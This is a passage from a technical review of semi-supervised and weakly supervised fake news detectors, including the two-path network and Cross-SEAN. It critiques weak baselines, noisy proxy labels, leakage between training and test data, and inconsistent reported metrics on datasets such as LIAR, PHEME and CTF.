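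Oliver and colleagues also found that earlier papers had exaggerated the benefits of unlabelled data, partly by comparing their methods with poorly tuned supervised models. One earlier study reported that a consistency method cut error from 34.85% to 12.36% on a standard set of small images with 4,000 labels. When Oliver and colleagues tuned both models equally, the supervised model's error was 20.26%, and the consistency method reduced it to 16.37%. VAT reduced it to 13.86%, and pseudo-labelling with a threshold to 17.78%. A different supervised network, chosen for its strong safeguards against memorising the training data, reached 13.4% with no unlabelled images.

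A model trained first on a large labelled collection of other photographs, and then on the same 4,000 images, had an error rate of 12.09%, lower than all of these. When the researchers removed classes similar to the target ones from the first collection, the rate was still only 12.91%. The same approach failed when the second task was reading house numbers, which look little like the photographs, so it too depends on old and new data being similar. The equivalent for rumours would be to train first on labelled posts about earlier events, and any semi-supervised detector should have to beat that.

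Scarce labels also make tuning difficult. Researchers usually choose settings such as VAT's ε or the self-training threshold by measuring accuracy on a separate labelled set. Oliver and colleagues calculated that estimating an error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 20,000 labelled examples. A team with 200 labelled posts about a new event could not reliably tell a good setting from a harmful one.

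The mismatch is slightly different in a pool of tweets, where some posts are neither fake nor genuine. A search for "flu spray" returns true and false claims, but also advertisements, jokes, questions and complaints about pharmacy queues. A self-training detector has only two labels, so it will eventually mark many of these other posts as fake or genuine.

Later researchers developed open-set methods, which estimate whether an unlabelled example belongs to any known class and give it little or no weight if it seems not to. This suits the experiment with animals, where a picture of a truck doesn't help the classifier, but it is riskier with breaking news. A filter that discards posts unlike the labelled ones would remove the advertisements, but it could also remove the first posts about the flu spray, because they don't resemble anything in the labelled set either.

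## The first fake news detectors trained with few labels, 2018 to 2020

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tried several ways to work around the label shortage. Some spread a few labels across similar articles, some replaced fact-checkers' verdicts with proxy labels that were easier to obtain, and others added consistency training to an ordinary neural network.

### Spreading labels between similar articles

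Bastidas Guacho, Abdali and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-supervised Content-based Detection of Misinformation via Tensor Embeddings*, linked each news article to the ones most like it and let the known labels spread along the links:

1. For each article, record which pairs of words occur within a few words of each other. This gives one grid per article, and stacking the grids gives a three-dimensional table, or tensor.
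2. Approximate the tensor with ten patterns, each a group of words that tend to occur together. Ten numbers, one for each pattern, then represent each article.
3. Link each article to the ten articles whose numbers are closest to its own.
4. Spread the known labels along the links.

In symbols, step 2 finds values for which

X(i, j, k) ≈ Σ over r of a_r(i) b_r(j) c_r(k)

where X(i, j, k) is 1 if words i and j occur close together in article k, and c_r(k) is the strength of pattern r in that article. Step 4 solves

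(I + aD − c′A) b = φ

Here φ holds the known labels (1 for genuine, −1 for fake, 0 for unknown) and b holds the resulting scores. I is the identity matrix, A records which pairs of articles are linked, and D counts each article's links. The constants are a = 4h²/(1 − 4h²) and c′ = 2h/(1 − 4h²), where h sets how strongly the method assumes that neighbours share a label.

In a chain of three articles where only the first is labelled, as fake, the scores are −1, −0.2 and −0.04 if h is 0.1. All three are classified as fake, but the score shrinks to a fifth of its previous value with each link.

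The largest test used 63,478 articles, half of them fake.

| Share of articles labelled | Number labelled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,270 | 70.9% |
| 5% | 3,174 | 69.1% |
| 10% | 6,348 | 70.8% |
| 30% | 19,043 | 73.4% |

The 2% result used 200 neighbours per article instead of 10. Fifteen times as many labels raised accuracy by only 2.5 points, so something other than the number of labels was limiting it.

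An article counted as fake if its website was on a list of unreliable sites, which also covered satire, clickbait and hate sites. No one had fact-checked the articles themselves. The fake articles came from 367 sites, about 86 from each, so even when only 2% of articles were labelled, a typical site had one or two with labels. Articles from one site often share subjects and stock phrases, so the graph may simply have linked articles from the same site. The model could then classify articles from publishers in its labelled data without learning anything about false stories elsewhere.

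On two smaller collections, Bastidas Guacho and colleagues compared the graph with supervised classifiers that had the same number of labels. With 45 labelled articles out of 150 on politics, the graph reached 75.4% and a support vector machine 67.4%. With about 14 labelled articles out of 137 in Bulgarian, the figures were 67.4% and 64.8%, a gap of about three articles. But the supervised classifiers used different descriptions of the text, such as counts of stylistic features. The graph's advantage could therefore come entirely from the tensor rather than from the unlabelled articles. Training a supervised classifier on the same ten numbers per article would have shown whether the unlabelled articles helped.

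The graph is also poorly suited to breaking news. The researchers removed punctuation and common words before building the tensor, so the remaining words mostly reflect a post's topic. The neighbours of a post about the flu spray would be other posts about the flu spray, both true and false. If the first post labelled were true, as is likely when true rumours are resolved sooner, the label "genuine" would spread to the whole group.

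### Labelling tweets by their source

A proxy label avoids fact-checking individual posts. In 2018, Helmstetter and Paulheim, in *Weakly Supervised Learning for Fake News Detection on Twitter*, collected 401,414 tweets from 65 sources with a reputation for fake news and 46 trustworthy ones. They labelled each tweet by its source, 110,787 as fake and 290,627 as genuine, so the only human judgements in the training set were the lists of sources.

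These labels were very noisy. When the researchers inspected a sample of the tweets labelled "fake", they found that only 15% were fake news, 40% were real news, and the rest were either not news or impossible to classify.

They nevertheless tested their classifiers on 232 other tweets. Half were tweets that journalists at the fact-checking site PolitiFact had judged false, all from sources outside the training set. For the other half, they took the tweets most similar to these from the trustworthy sources and removed them from the training set. The best F1 was 0.77 from the tweet alone and 0.90 with information about the account, such as its number of followers. Calling every tweet fake would give an F1 of 0.67.

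The noise did less harm than one might expect because most of the wrong labels were on real news. Unreliable sources post plenty of real news, but trustworthy ones seldom post fake news. If the inspected sample is typical, about 44,000 real news tweets had the wrong label, while 290,627 had the right one. A classifier that recognises real news will therefore give it about a 13% chance of being fake, well below 50%. Fake news appears almost entirely under the "fake" label, so its score stays high. Helmstetter and Paulheim offer the same explanation without the arithmetic, noting that the same real stories appear in both classes and that the real news class is nearly three times as large.

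This does not protect tweets that are not news. Up to 50,000 tweets that were not news, or that nobody could decide about, were labelled "fake", so a classifier could learn to flag chat and advertisements. The test would not have revealed this, because it contained only fact-checked claims and similar tweets from news outlets. The 0.90 is also too favourable, because all the genuine test tweets came from accounts in the training set, and a classifier with account information could recognise them.

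In follow-up experiments, the pair trained directly on the 232 tweets, using cross-validation, and F1 was in the same range as with the noisy labels. Adding descriptions of topic and wording learned from the large collection raised F1 by three to four points. Those descriptions did not use the noisy labels, so the gain is slight evidence that the text of unlabelled tweets can help by itself.

### Labels from users' reactions

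Readers' behaviour is another source of proxy labels. *Detecting Fake News with Weak Social Supervision* (Shu, Awadallah and colleagues, 2019) uses "weak social supervision" to mean training signals drawn from the people who share a story, what they write about it and how they are connected. *Leveraging Multi-Source Weak Social Supervision* (Shu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) turns three such signals into labelling rules. The first rule labels an article fake if the posts sharing it vary widely in sentiment, the second if the people sharing it are strongly partisan, and the third if those people have low credibility scores. On articles with known labels, the rules were right 59%, 74% and 74% of the time, respectively.

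The researchers trained a classifier on both kinds of label. Alongside it, they trained a second network to weight each proxy label so as to reduce the classifier's errors on a separate set of articles with reliable labels. The finished classifier needed only an article's text, so it could assess a story before anyone had shared it.

This study included the obvious comparisons, which many studies of the period left out. The figures below are accuracies for RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on articles from two fact-checking sites.

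| Training labels | GossipCop | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable labels only | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Proxy labels only | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Both, treated alike | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Both, with learned weights | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Proxy labels helped on GossipCop even without weights. On PolitiFact, adding them without weights made the classifier worse, perhaps because Shu and colleagues reused rule thresholds they had set on GossipCop. The PolitiFact test set had only about 60 articles, so the five-point gain over reliable labels alone amounts to about three articles.

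### The two-path network

Reputations and reactions are of little use when an unknown account has just posted something. The method in *Two-path Deep Semi-supervised Learning for Timely Fake News Detection* (Dong, Victor and Qian, 2020) needed only the text of the posts and labels for a few of them. It used convolutional networks, which slide small filters over a sentence a few words at a time to pick out telling phrases.

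Each post first passes through a shared network and then through two separate branches, which produce two sets of scores, z and z′. For a batch B of posts, of which those in S have labels, the loss is

L = −(1/|B|) Σ over labelled i of log softmax(z_i)[y_i] + w(t) × (1/(C|B|)) Σ over all i of ‖z_i − z′_i‖²

where C is the number of classes and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The first term is cross-entropy, which is large when the first branch gives a low probability to the correct label y. The second is the squared difference between the branches, and it needs no labels. Its weight w(t) starts at zero and grows during training, so the labelled posts dominate at first.

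Suppose the first branch gives a post scores of 1.2 for fake and −0.4 for genuine, and the second gives 0.8 and 0.2. The first branch's probability of fake is then 0.83. If the post is labelled fake, the cross-entropy is −ln 0.83, or 0.18. The mean squared difference between the two branches' scores is (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26, whether or not the post has a label.

This is a form of consistency training that varies the network instead of the post. The branches have different weights, and they differ further because dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. Dong and colleagues chose this design because it is harder to alter text than images without changing the meaning.

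The second branch is trained without labels, only to match the first branch's scores, while the first is trained partly to match the second's. Both branches can eliminate the penalty by giving every post the same scores, so only the labelled posts train the network to distinguish fake posts from genuine ones. With 1% of posts labelled and batches of 128, each batch contains about one or two labelled posts.

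### LIAR and the score for calling everything fake

The first test used LIAR, a collection of 12,836 short statements, mostly by American politicians, that PolitiFact had rated. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced it with six ratings: pants on fire, false, barely true, half true, mostly true and true. Judging these statements from their wording is hard. Wang's best text-only model predicted the right rating 27.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for always choosing the most common rating.

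Dong and colleagues reduced the six ratings to two, counting "true" as real and the other five, including "mostly true", as fake. With 1% of the training labels, about 100 statements, their network reached 79.8% accuracy and an F1 of 88.6%. With 30%, it reached 83.4% accuracy and an F1 of 90.9%. They concluded that the network could detect fake news effectively with very few labels.

The class counts lead to a different conclusion. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) lists 208 "true" statements among 1,267 in the test set. A program that calls every statement fake would therefore score

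- accuracy = precision = (1,267 − 208)/1,267 = 0.836
- recall = 1
- F1 = 2 × 0.836 × 1/(0.836 + 1) = 0.911

A loading error left 16 statements out of this copy of the test set, which could change the share of fake statements by about one percentage point at most. The F1 is this high because fake statements make up five-sixths of the data.

| Model | Labels used | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
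|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-path network | 1% | 79.8% | 83.6% | 94.3% | 88.6% |
| Two-path network | 30% | 83.4% | 83.6% | 99.6% | 90.9% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 100% | 85.0% | 83.6% | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| Calling everything fake | None | 83.6% | 83.6% | 100% | 91.1% |

The two-path network's precision was 83.6%, the same as the share of fake statements in the whole test set, so picking statements at random would have been just as precise. The 1% version classified about 6% of the fake statements as true, and about 6% of the true ones. More labels raised the scores only because the network came closer to classifying every statement as fake.

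Only the ordinary network trained on all the labels has a reported accuracy above the baseline, at 85.0%. But with this share of fake statements, the precision and recall in the same row imply an accuracy of about 83.5%. The same calculation reproduces both of the two-path network's accuracies to within a tenth of a point, so the 85.0% is probably an error.

Even a fully labelled model learned almost nothing in this test, so the test could not have shown a benefit from unlabelled statements and is not evidence that they are useless. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* instead splits LIAR's truth ratings in the middle, counting "half true" and above as true. With this split, 44% of the test statements are false, and labelling every statement false gets an F1 of only 0.61.

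### PHEME and falling recall

The second test was closer to the problem of breaking news. Dong and colleagues took 92,499 tweets about the five largest events in PHEME, trained on four events, and tested on the fifth. The figures below are averages over the five events, and F1 is for the fake class only.

| Model | Labels used | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-path network | 1% | 56.2% | 38.8% | 18.7% | 21.1% |
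| Two-path network | 10% | 59.8% | 40.4% | 7.1% | 10.5% |
| Two-path network | 30% | 60.6% | 41.1% | 4.8% | 6.8% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 100% | 61.8% | 50.8% | 17.6% | 24.0% |
| Calling everything genuine | None | 62.0% | None flagged | 0% | 0% |
| Calling everything fake | None | 38.0% | 38.0% | 100% | 53.5% |

The last two rows are calculated from the number of fake and genuine tweets in each event. Genuine tweets make up 43.4%, 81.2%, 64.4%, 72.5% and 48.3% of the five events, an average of 62.0%. At every share of labels, the two-path network was less accurate than a program that calls everything genuine. Its F1 was also far below that of a program that calls everything fake. The same was true of all six models in the study trained with all the labels, the best of which had an F1 of 31.2%.

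Recall, the share of fake tweets the network caught, fell from 18.7% with 1% of the labels to 4.8% with 30%. Accuracy rose because the network flagged fewer tweets overall, and most tweets were genuine. The pattern across single events fits this explanation. As labels increased, accuracy rose for the *Charlie Hebdo* shooting, the Sydney siege and the Ferguson unrest, where most tweets were genuine, but fell for the Germanwings crash and the Ottawa shooting, where slightly more than half were fake. On both LIAR and PHEME, the network shifted towards the more common class in its training data, which was "fake" in LIAR and "genuine" in PHEME.

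Dong and colleagues say F1 fell because their training procedure optimises accuracy, not F1, and because the training events differ from the test event. The highest-ranked words varied greatly between events, and even an ordinary word like "thank" mattered more in some events than in others. They argue that this mismatch becomes more serious as the network gets more labelled data.

Distribution shift probably explains much of the poor performance, since even the fully labelled models did badly. It explains the fall in recall less well. If more labels from old events made the mismatch worse, a model trained on all the labels should have had the lowest recall. But the ordinary convolutional network, which had all of them, reached 17.6%, more than three times the recall of the two-path network with 30% of the labels. The comparison is loose because the two networks differ in other ways. Still,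 the agreement penalty may have contributed to the fall, since the branches agree most easily when they give every tweet the same answer.

### What "fake" meant on PHEME

In Dong and colleagues' experiments on PHEME, the "fake" class probably contained rumours of any kind, not just false ones, and the "true" class contained tweets that were not about rumours. They counted 5,952 of 21,658 Ferguson tweets as fake, or 27%. According to *All-in-one*, 284 of the 1,143 Ferguson conversations, or 25%, were about rumours, but only 8 were about false rumours. The proportion counted as fake also follows the share of rumours in the other four events.

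*ISBC* (2026) counts 1,972 rumours in these five events, of which 1,008 turned out to be true and 393 false. About half of the conversations in the "fake" class were therefore about true claims. The class also includes replies, so a reply saying "this isn't true" under a rumour would have been labelled fake.

An earlier version of the study, *Deep Two-path Semi-supervised Learning for Fake News Detection* (Dong, Victor and colleagues, 2019), had reported much better results. On the same five events, the network's average F1 was 53.9% with 5% of the labels, 61.5% with 10% and 58.0% with 30%. Dong, Victor and colleagues said that it coped better than supervised models when training and test data differed, because it was less prone to overfitting, but in the version from a year later most of the supervised models scored higher.

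Some of the 2019 figures cannot be right. For *Charlie Hebdo* with 30% of the labels, precision is 55.6%, recall is 33.3% and F1 is 71.4%, but F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it cannot be higher than both. Other figures seem to come from very few tweets. For Germanwings with 10% of the labels, precision is exactly 56.00% and recall is exactly 100%. Flagging all 4,651 tweets about the crash would have given a precision of 56.70%, whereas flagging 25 tweets, 14 of them fake, gives 56.00%. The batch size was 25, so the scores may come from a single batch.

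### The missing comparison

In both versions of the study, the supervised models trained on every available label. Dong and colleagues considered it a success that their network performed nearly as well with 1% of the labels. But neither version included a supervised model trained on only that 1%, so the experiments did not measure what the unlabelled posts contributed. The simplest ablation would have been to keep w(t) at zero throughout, so that the shared network and the first branch learned from the labelled posts alone. Any drop in accuracy would have shown how much the second branch and the unlabelled posts had added.

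The unlabelled PHEME tweets also came only from the four training events. In the flu spray example, the network could learn from unlabelled posts about earlier vaccine scares, but not from the thousands of posts about the spray available by 10:00.

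## Cross-SEAN and its 21.85 million unlabelled tweets, 2021

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Paka, Bansal and colleagues (2021) built Cross-SEAN to address both the shortage of labels and the failure of detectors on emerging misinformation, meaning false claims about topics absent from the training data. The detector learned from about 45,000 labelled tweets and 21.85 million unlabelled ones, more than 200 times as many tweets as Dong and colleagues had taken from PHEME. They expected it to learn how people write tweets from the unlabelled ones, and to get facts missing from its training data through web searches.

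### The CTF dataset

Paka and colleagues first built a dataset, CTF (COVID-19 Twitter Fake News). They defined fake tweets as those that contradicted statements from government health organisations, and genuine tweets as those from the organisations' own accounts. In practice, they also counted other people's tweets as genuine if the tweets linked to a reliable page.

The tweets came from existing collections, official accounts and searches for terms such as "covid19", "wuhan" and "bioweapon". The team also gathered claims and web pages that fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact had rated, along with health agencies' pages correcting common myths. Four automatic rules then produced most of the labels.

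| Rule | Fake | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet links to a page already rated | 5,300 | 7,500 |
| A health body's official account posted it | None | 10,000 |
| It closely resembles a checked statement | 9,700 | Not given |
| It contradicts or supports a checked statement | 10,600 | Not given |
| Reported total | 26,706 | 18,555 |

The rules account for all but about 1,100 tweets of each kind. *People Still Care About Facts* (Silva, Ceschin and colleagues, 2020) attributes the extra genuine tweets to the language models behind the last two rules.

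For the resemblance rule, BERT converted each tweet and each checked statement into a vector. A tweet took its label from a statement if their vectors were similar enough, with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.9 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). This can mislabel corrections, because "5G does not spread the virus" shares most of its words with the claim it denies.

The last rule distinguishes such sentences better. It uses a version of RoBERTa trained on pairs of sentences to recognise whether one contradicts the other, follows from it or does neither. If a health agency has stated that 5G does not spread the virus, a tweet claiming that 5G spreads it contradicts the statement and counts as fake.

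The two language models supplied about 20,300 of the "fake" labels, or 76%. Cross-SEAN therefore dealt with the label shortage mainly by adding pseudo-labels before training began. This step depended on statements that someone had already checked, and there would be none about the flu spray at 10:00 on Monday.

Three annotators with experience in fact verification then checked 8,000 tweets labelled fake and 8,000 labelled genuine. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.82, and on average 92% of the automatic labels matched theirs. Tweets from official accounts were genuine almost by definition, so most of the wrong labels were probably on tweets labelled fake. If all of them were, 16% of the fake labels would be wrong. The annotators could also look at the account when a tweet's text gave too little context, so some of their labels may reflect who posted the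 tweet.

The size of CTF is uncertain. A follow-up paper on early detection, *Combining exogenous and endogenous signals with a semi-supervised co-attention network* (Bansal, Paka and colleagues, 2021), lists 72,578 labelled tweets and 259,469 unlabelled ones. That is 60% more labelled tweets than the original paper reported, but only about 1/84 of its 21.85 million unlabelled ones. When Silva and colleagues collected their data, only 2,000 fake and 2,000 genuine tweets were available.

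### One tweet through the network

Suppose Cross-SEAN receives the flu spray tweet at 9:02, two minutes after someone posts it. The network takes four inputs: the text, ten features of the tweet, eight features of the account and ten sentences from the web.

An embedding layer turns each of the tweet's 16 words into 300 numbers. A bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network) then processes the words forwards and backwards, updating a running summary after each one. This gives every word 1,024 numbers, 512 from each direction, which depend on the words before and after it.

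Attention combines the 16 sets of numbers into one. If h_t is the set for word t and f is the LSTM's final summary, then

a_t = exp(h_t · f) / Σ over all words s of exp(h_s · f)

v = Σ over t of a_t h_t

The weight a_t is larger for words that match the final summary better. In a three-word tweet with match scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The result, v, represents the whole text.

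The tweet features include the numbers of hashtags, links, likes and retweets, whether the tweet is a retweet, and a score for the websites it links to. The account features include the account's follower count, how often it posts and whether Twitter has verified it. To combine the two groups, Paka and colleagues used cross-stitch units, which Misra, Shrivastava and colleagues had designed for image networks in *Cross-stitch Networks for Multi-task Learning* (2016).

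Misra and colleagues wanted to train two networks on related tasks, such as outlining objects and estimating which way surfaces face, without deciding in advance how much the networks should share. A cross-stitch unit takes a value from each network, x_A and x_B, and passes on two mixtures:

x′_A = α_AA x_A + α_AB x_B

x′_B = α_BA x_A + α_BB x_B

Training adjusts the four weights. If α_AB and α_BA are zero, the networks share nothing. If they are 0.1 and the other two weights are 0.9, values of 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.56 and 0.24.

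Cross-SEAN has only one task, so its cross-stitch unit mixes tweet features with account features rather than features from different tasks. Each output has a weight for every input, so the unit is an ordinary fully connected layer. At the start of training, it passes its inputs through unchanged.

To find the web sentences, the program shortens the tweet into a Google query and takes the sentences in the top results that most resemble the tweet. Paka and colleagues call these sentences external knowledge and describe their sources as trusted, but they mention only the top search results when explaining the method. The selected sentences may be unreliable, since the sentence most like a rumour may be a copy of it.

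Cross-SEAN combines the mixed tweet features with the text and processes the account features and the web sentences in separate layers. Its final layers use all of these to compute the probability that the tweet is fake.

### Two uses for the unlabelled tweets

Paka and colleagues used about half of the unlabelled tweets to tune the word embeddings before the main training. Tuning can place "jab" close to "vaccine" even if no labelled tweet contains "jab". This is a limited form of continued pretraining because it tunes only the embedding layer, and the LSTM starts learning only in the main training.

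The other half went into virtual adversarial training (VAT), which penalises the model if a small change to a tweet's word embeddings changes its prediction. The full objective is

L = λ_ML L_ML + λ_AT L_AT + λ_VAT L_VAT

where all three weights λ are 1. L_ML is the ordinary cross-entropy on labelled tweets. L_AT is the cross-entropy after the change to the embeddings that most reduces the probability of the correct label, so it also needs labels. L_VAT is the VAT loss, averaged over labelled and unlabelled tweets.

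If the model rates a labelled fake tweet 0.90 likely to be fake, and both kinds of change lower this to 0.60, then L_ML is −ln 0.90, or 0.11; L_AT is −ln 0.60, or 0.51; and L_VAT is 0.23. An unlabelled tweet with the same predictions contributes only L_VAT.

Cross-SEAN applies the changes used in virtual adversarial training (VAT) only to the text. A model that used only the account features would give the same prediction however the words changed, so it would have no VAT penalty. Training on the unlabelled tweets therefore does not necessarily push the model to use writing style, and could even push it towards the other inputs.

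*Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function* (Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov, 2019) uses a similar network and objective, but its objective has a fourth term, entropy minimisation, which rewards confident predictions. On IMDB film reviews, cross-entropy alone gave an error rate of 6.43%. Adding VAT on the labelled reviews lowered it to 5.98%, and extending VAT to unlabelled reviews lowered it to 5.52%. Adding entropy minimisation as well lowered it to 4.47%, and using all four terms gave 4.32%. Cross-SEAN leaves out entropy minimisation, so these results do not show how much its own combination of terms should gain.

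Sachan and colleagues also found that the benefit of adding unlabelled film reviews levelled off at 25,000, the same as the number of labelled reviews, and that the error rate rose sharply beyond that. They suggest keeping the two sets about the same size. Cross-SEAN's VAT half has about 260 unlabelled tweets for every labelled one in the training set. The results may differ for tweets, but Paka and colleagues report no experiment with a smaller pool, so it is unclear whether 21.85 million tweets helped more than 50,000 would have.

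It is also unclear how many unlabelled tweets went through the whole network. According to the paper, unlabelled tweets had the same four inputs as labelled ones, including web sentences. Collecting those sentences for the VAT half would have required about 11 million Google searches.

### The comparison with seven other models

Paka and colleagues tested Cross-SEAN on a fifth of the human-checked tweets, or about 3,200. The rest of CTF, about 42,000 tweets, was the labelled training set. The last column of the table is not in their paper. It is the share of fake tweets in the test set that each model's accuracy (A), precision (P) and recall (R) imply, assuming that precision and recall refer to fake tweets:

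share = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

| Model | Inputs besides text | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1HAN | None | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 15% |
| 16HLT-HAN | None | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 24% |
| MTL | Tweet features | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 49% |
| 3HAN | Unlabelled tweets | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 26% |
| MixText | Unlabelled tweets | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 39% |
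| CSI | Account features | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 41% |
| dEFEND | Account features | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 38% |
| Cross-SEAN | All of these and web sentences | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.961 | 0.953 | 49% |

Cross-SEAN's F1 is nine points above that of dEFEND, the next best model, but this margin is unreliable. If all eight models classified the same tweets, each model's scores should imply the same share of fake tweets. Instead, the implied share ranges from 15% to 49%, and rounding can't explain a gap that large. Paka and colleagues say that the test set kept the proportions of the full dataset, which is 59% fake. Some of the figures must therefore be wrong, or come from different tweets or different ways of averaging.

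In the follow-up paper, Bansal and colleagues say they drew a new test set, but their scores for dEFEND, CSI and MixText are all within 0.01 of those above, so the matter remains unsettled.

Even if every figure is right, the comparison does not show what the unlabelled tweets contributed. No other model had all of Cross-SEAN's inputs, and dEFEND did slightly better without unlabelled tweets than MixText did with them. Some of the models were also a poor fit for the task. 3HAN, for instance, analyses headlines, which tweets don't have. Removing one part of Cross-SEAN at a time is a fairer test, which Paka and colleagues did for the three losses.

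### Recognising the source

A model could do well on CTF partly by recognising who posted a tweet. More than half of the genuine tweets came from health bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Genuine tweets averaged 143 likes and fake ones 4, which Paka and colleagues attribute to the health bodies' popularity. A few very popular tweets can greatly raise an average, so the typical difference may be smaller.

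Likes are also misleading for breaking news. An accurate warning from a pharmacist has no likes in its first minute, so its like count makes it resemble CTF's fake tweets more than the genuine ones.

Links have a similar problem. About 80% of genuine tweets contained one, compared with 33% of fake tweets. A program that labelled tweets genuine if they contained a link and fake otherwise would be right 72% of the time. Links had also determined about 12,800 of the labels, and the model received a score for the linked websites as one of its inputs.

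Removing the account features, likes and links would not fully solve this, because the wording of the tweets also differs by source and topic. The table gives the number of labelled tweets for the main search terms.

| Term | Fake | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| bioweapon | 4,978 | 0 |
| vaccine | 3,620 | 221 |
| trump | 2,874 | 439 |
| china | 2,677 | 515 |
| WHO | 493 | 4,018 |
| at home | 0 | 4,552 |

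A rule that labels tweets under "WHO" and "at home" as genuine, and those under the other four terms as fake, classifies 93% of these 24,387 tweets correctly, assuming no tweet appears under two terms. This is close to Cross-SEAN's accuracy on its test set, which contains different tweets.

Some of these patterns were bound to change. For example, 94% of the tweets containing "vaccine" were fake, but Paka and colleagues note that vaccines were still under development when they analysed the data. Once health agencies began announcing vaccination campaigns, the word would appear in many genuine tweets, a shift that unlabelled tweets could not have revealed.

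González Silot, Martínez Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement*, tested how well patterns learned from CTF apply elsewhere. They trained a text-only classifier on CTF, starting from a language model already trained on 97 million tweets. Its macro-F1 was 96.5% on CTF, but 26.1% and 31.0% on two other collections of tweets about COVID-19. Both of these scores are below the 32% to 35% that giving every tweet the same label would achieve, which suggests that some signs of a genuine tweet in CTF were signs of a fake one elsewhere.

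They then removed links, hashtags, emoticons and usernames from the tweets, and replaced the names of people, places and organisations with general categories. After retraining, macro-F1 was still 96.5% on CTF and rose to 66.3% and 41.9% on the other two collections. The study's text and tables give different figures for the improvement, so its exact size is uncertain. Still, a model could score above 95% on CTF without account features or web searches, and a high score there did not mean it could detect false claims in other tweets about the same pandemic.

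Copies of the same tweet may have raised the scores further. About 64% of the fake tweets and 35% of the genuine ones were retweets. Paka and colleagues divided CTF by tweet, not by claim, so one copy could be in the training set and another in the test set. Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, found identical texts in the training and test data when Twitter15 and Twitter16 were split randomly. Twitter15 also has 80 posts about the death of the actor Paul Walker, all labelled true, and 78 of them contain "paul walker", so a model could predict the label from the name. When Wu and Hooi kept each event entirely in either training or test data, the best accuracy on Twitter16 fell from 90.2% to 44.3%. They did not test CTF, but its split also allows tweets about the same event in both sets.

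Knowing the source is useful, since a reader would also give more weight to a warning from a medicines regulator. Wu and Hooi improved accuracy on unseen events by combining each post with its publisher's other posts. This worked because most publishers in their data posted mainly true or mainly false claims, but it does not help with an account that has no earlier posts.

### The browser extension

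Paka and colleagues also tried Cross-SEAN outside CTF, as a browser extension called Chrome-SEAN that checks a tweet in about 1.2 seconds. They showed 35 users some human-checked tweets that were not in the training set and asked them to try similar ones. The users tested 215 tweets and judged 203 (94%) of the predictions correct.

These tweets were in some ways harder to classify than those in CTF. Two-thirds were less than a week old, 85% had fewer than ten retweets, and 53% came from accounts with fewer than five tweets, so the model could seldom have relied on a popular account or a long history. This is the paper's best evidence that Cross-SEAN does more than recognise health bodies.

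This evidence is limited, though, because the users decided whether each prediction was right. Paka and colleagues do not say how they established the true labels, and the users gave their ratings after seeing the model's answer. Allen and colleagues found that even professional fact-checkers often disagree. Paka and colleagues also do not report how many of the 215 tweets were fake, so readers cannot calculate how well a program would have done by giving every tweet the same label.

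The extension can retrain the model when a user disagrees with a prediction made with less than 60% confidence. This provides new labels with little effort, but it assumes the user is right, and the tweets that produce disagreement may be the ones users find hardest to judge.

### Scarce labels and emerging claims

Cross-SEAN was supposed to solve a shortage of labels, but Paka and colleagues trained it only on the full labelled set of about 42,000 tweets, most of them labelled automatically. Unlabelled data usually adds least when the labelled set is this large. They could have tested whether unlabelled tweets can replace labelled ones by training the model on 200 or 2,000 labels, with and without the unlabelled pool.

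The researchers also did not recreate the conditions of a new rumour, since the test tweets came from the same collection as the training tweets and they did not hold back tweets from later dates or on unfamiliar topics. Their claim about emerging misinformation rests mainly on the web sentences, and they say only that Cross-SEAN "partially generalises".

Searching the web is a sensible way to deal with new claims, because the results can contain facts that are in neither the labelled nor the unlabelled tweets. But the paper describes external knowledge as information from the time of the test, not the time of the tweet. A search for an old rumour can therefore return the fact-check that debunked it, perhaps the same one that supplied the tweet's label. That help is not available to a search for the flu spray at 9:02 on Monday, because the fact-check will not appear until Wednesday.

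Paka and colleagues acknowledge that the informal language of tweets can make the search results noisy, and that trusted news sites may be biased on political topics. They also note that external knowledge may not be enough for "complete robustness and early detection", and that they tuned Cross-SEAN specifically for COVID-19 and had not tested it on other fake news.

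## What unlabelled tweets teach about writing style

Paka and colleagues say Cross-SEAN uses unlabelled tweets to learn "the writing style of tweets in general". A model can learn something about style from 21.85 million tweets. Whether that helps it detect false tweets depends on what "style" means and whether false and genuine tweets differ in style.

### Three meanings of "style"

"Style" can mean how people write tweets on any subject, such as keeping them short, dropping apostrophes, and using hashtags, emoji and abbreviations like "smh" (shaking my head). It can also mean how people write about one topic, including the names and nicknames they give a vaccine. But a detector mainly needs to know how the wording of false tweets differs from that of genuine ones.

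A model can learn general writing habits and topic vocabulary directly from unlabelled text, because the text contains the answers. If training hides "smh" in the post "no flu spray left at any pharmacy smh", the original post supplies the correct answer. If other posts say "no nasal vaccine left at any pharmacy", the model learns that "flu spray" and "nasal vaccine" are interchangeable. But hiding words in "It causes seizures" can't teach a model whether the spray causes seizures, because the post doesn't contain that answer.

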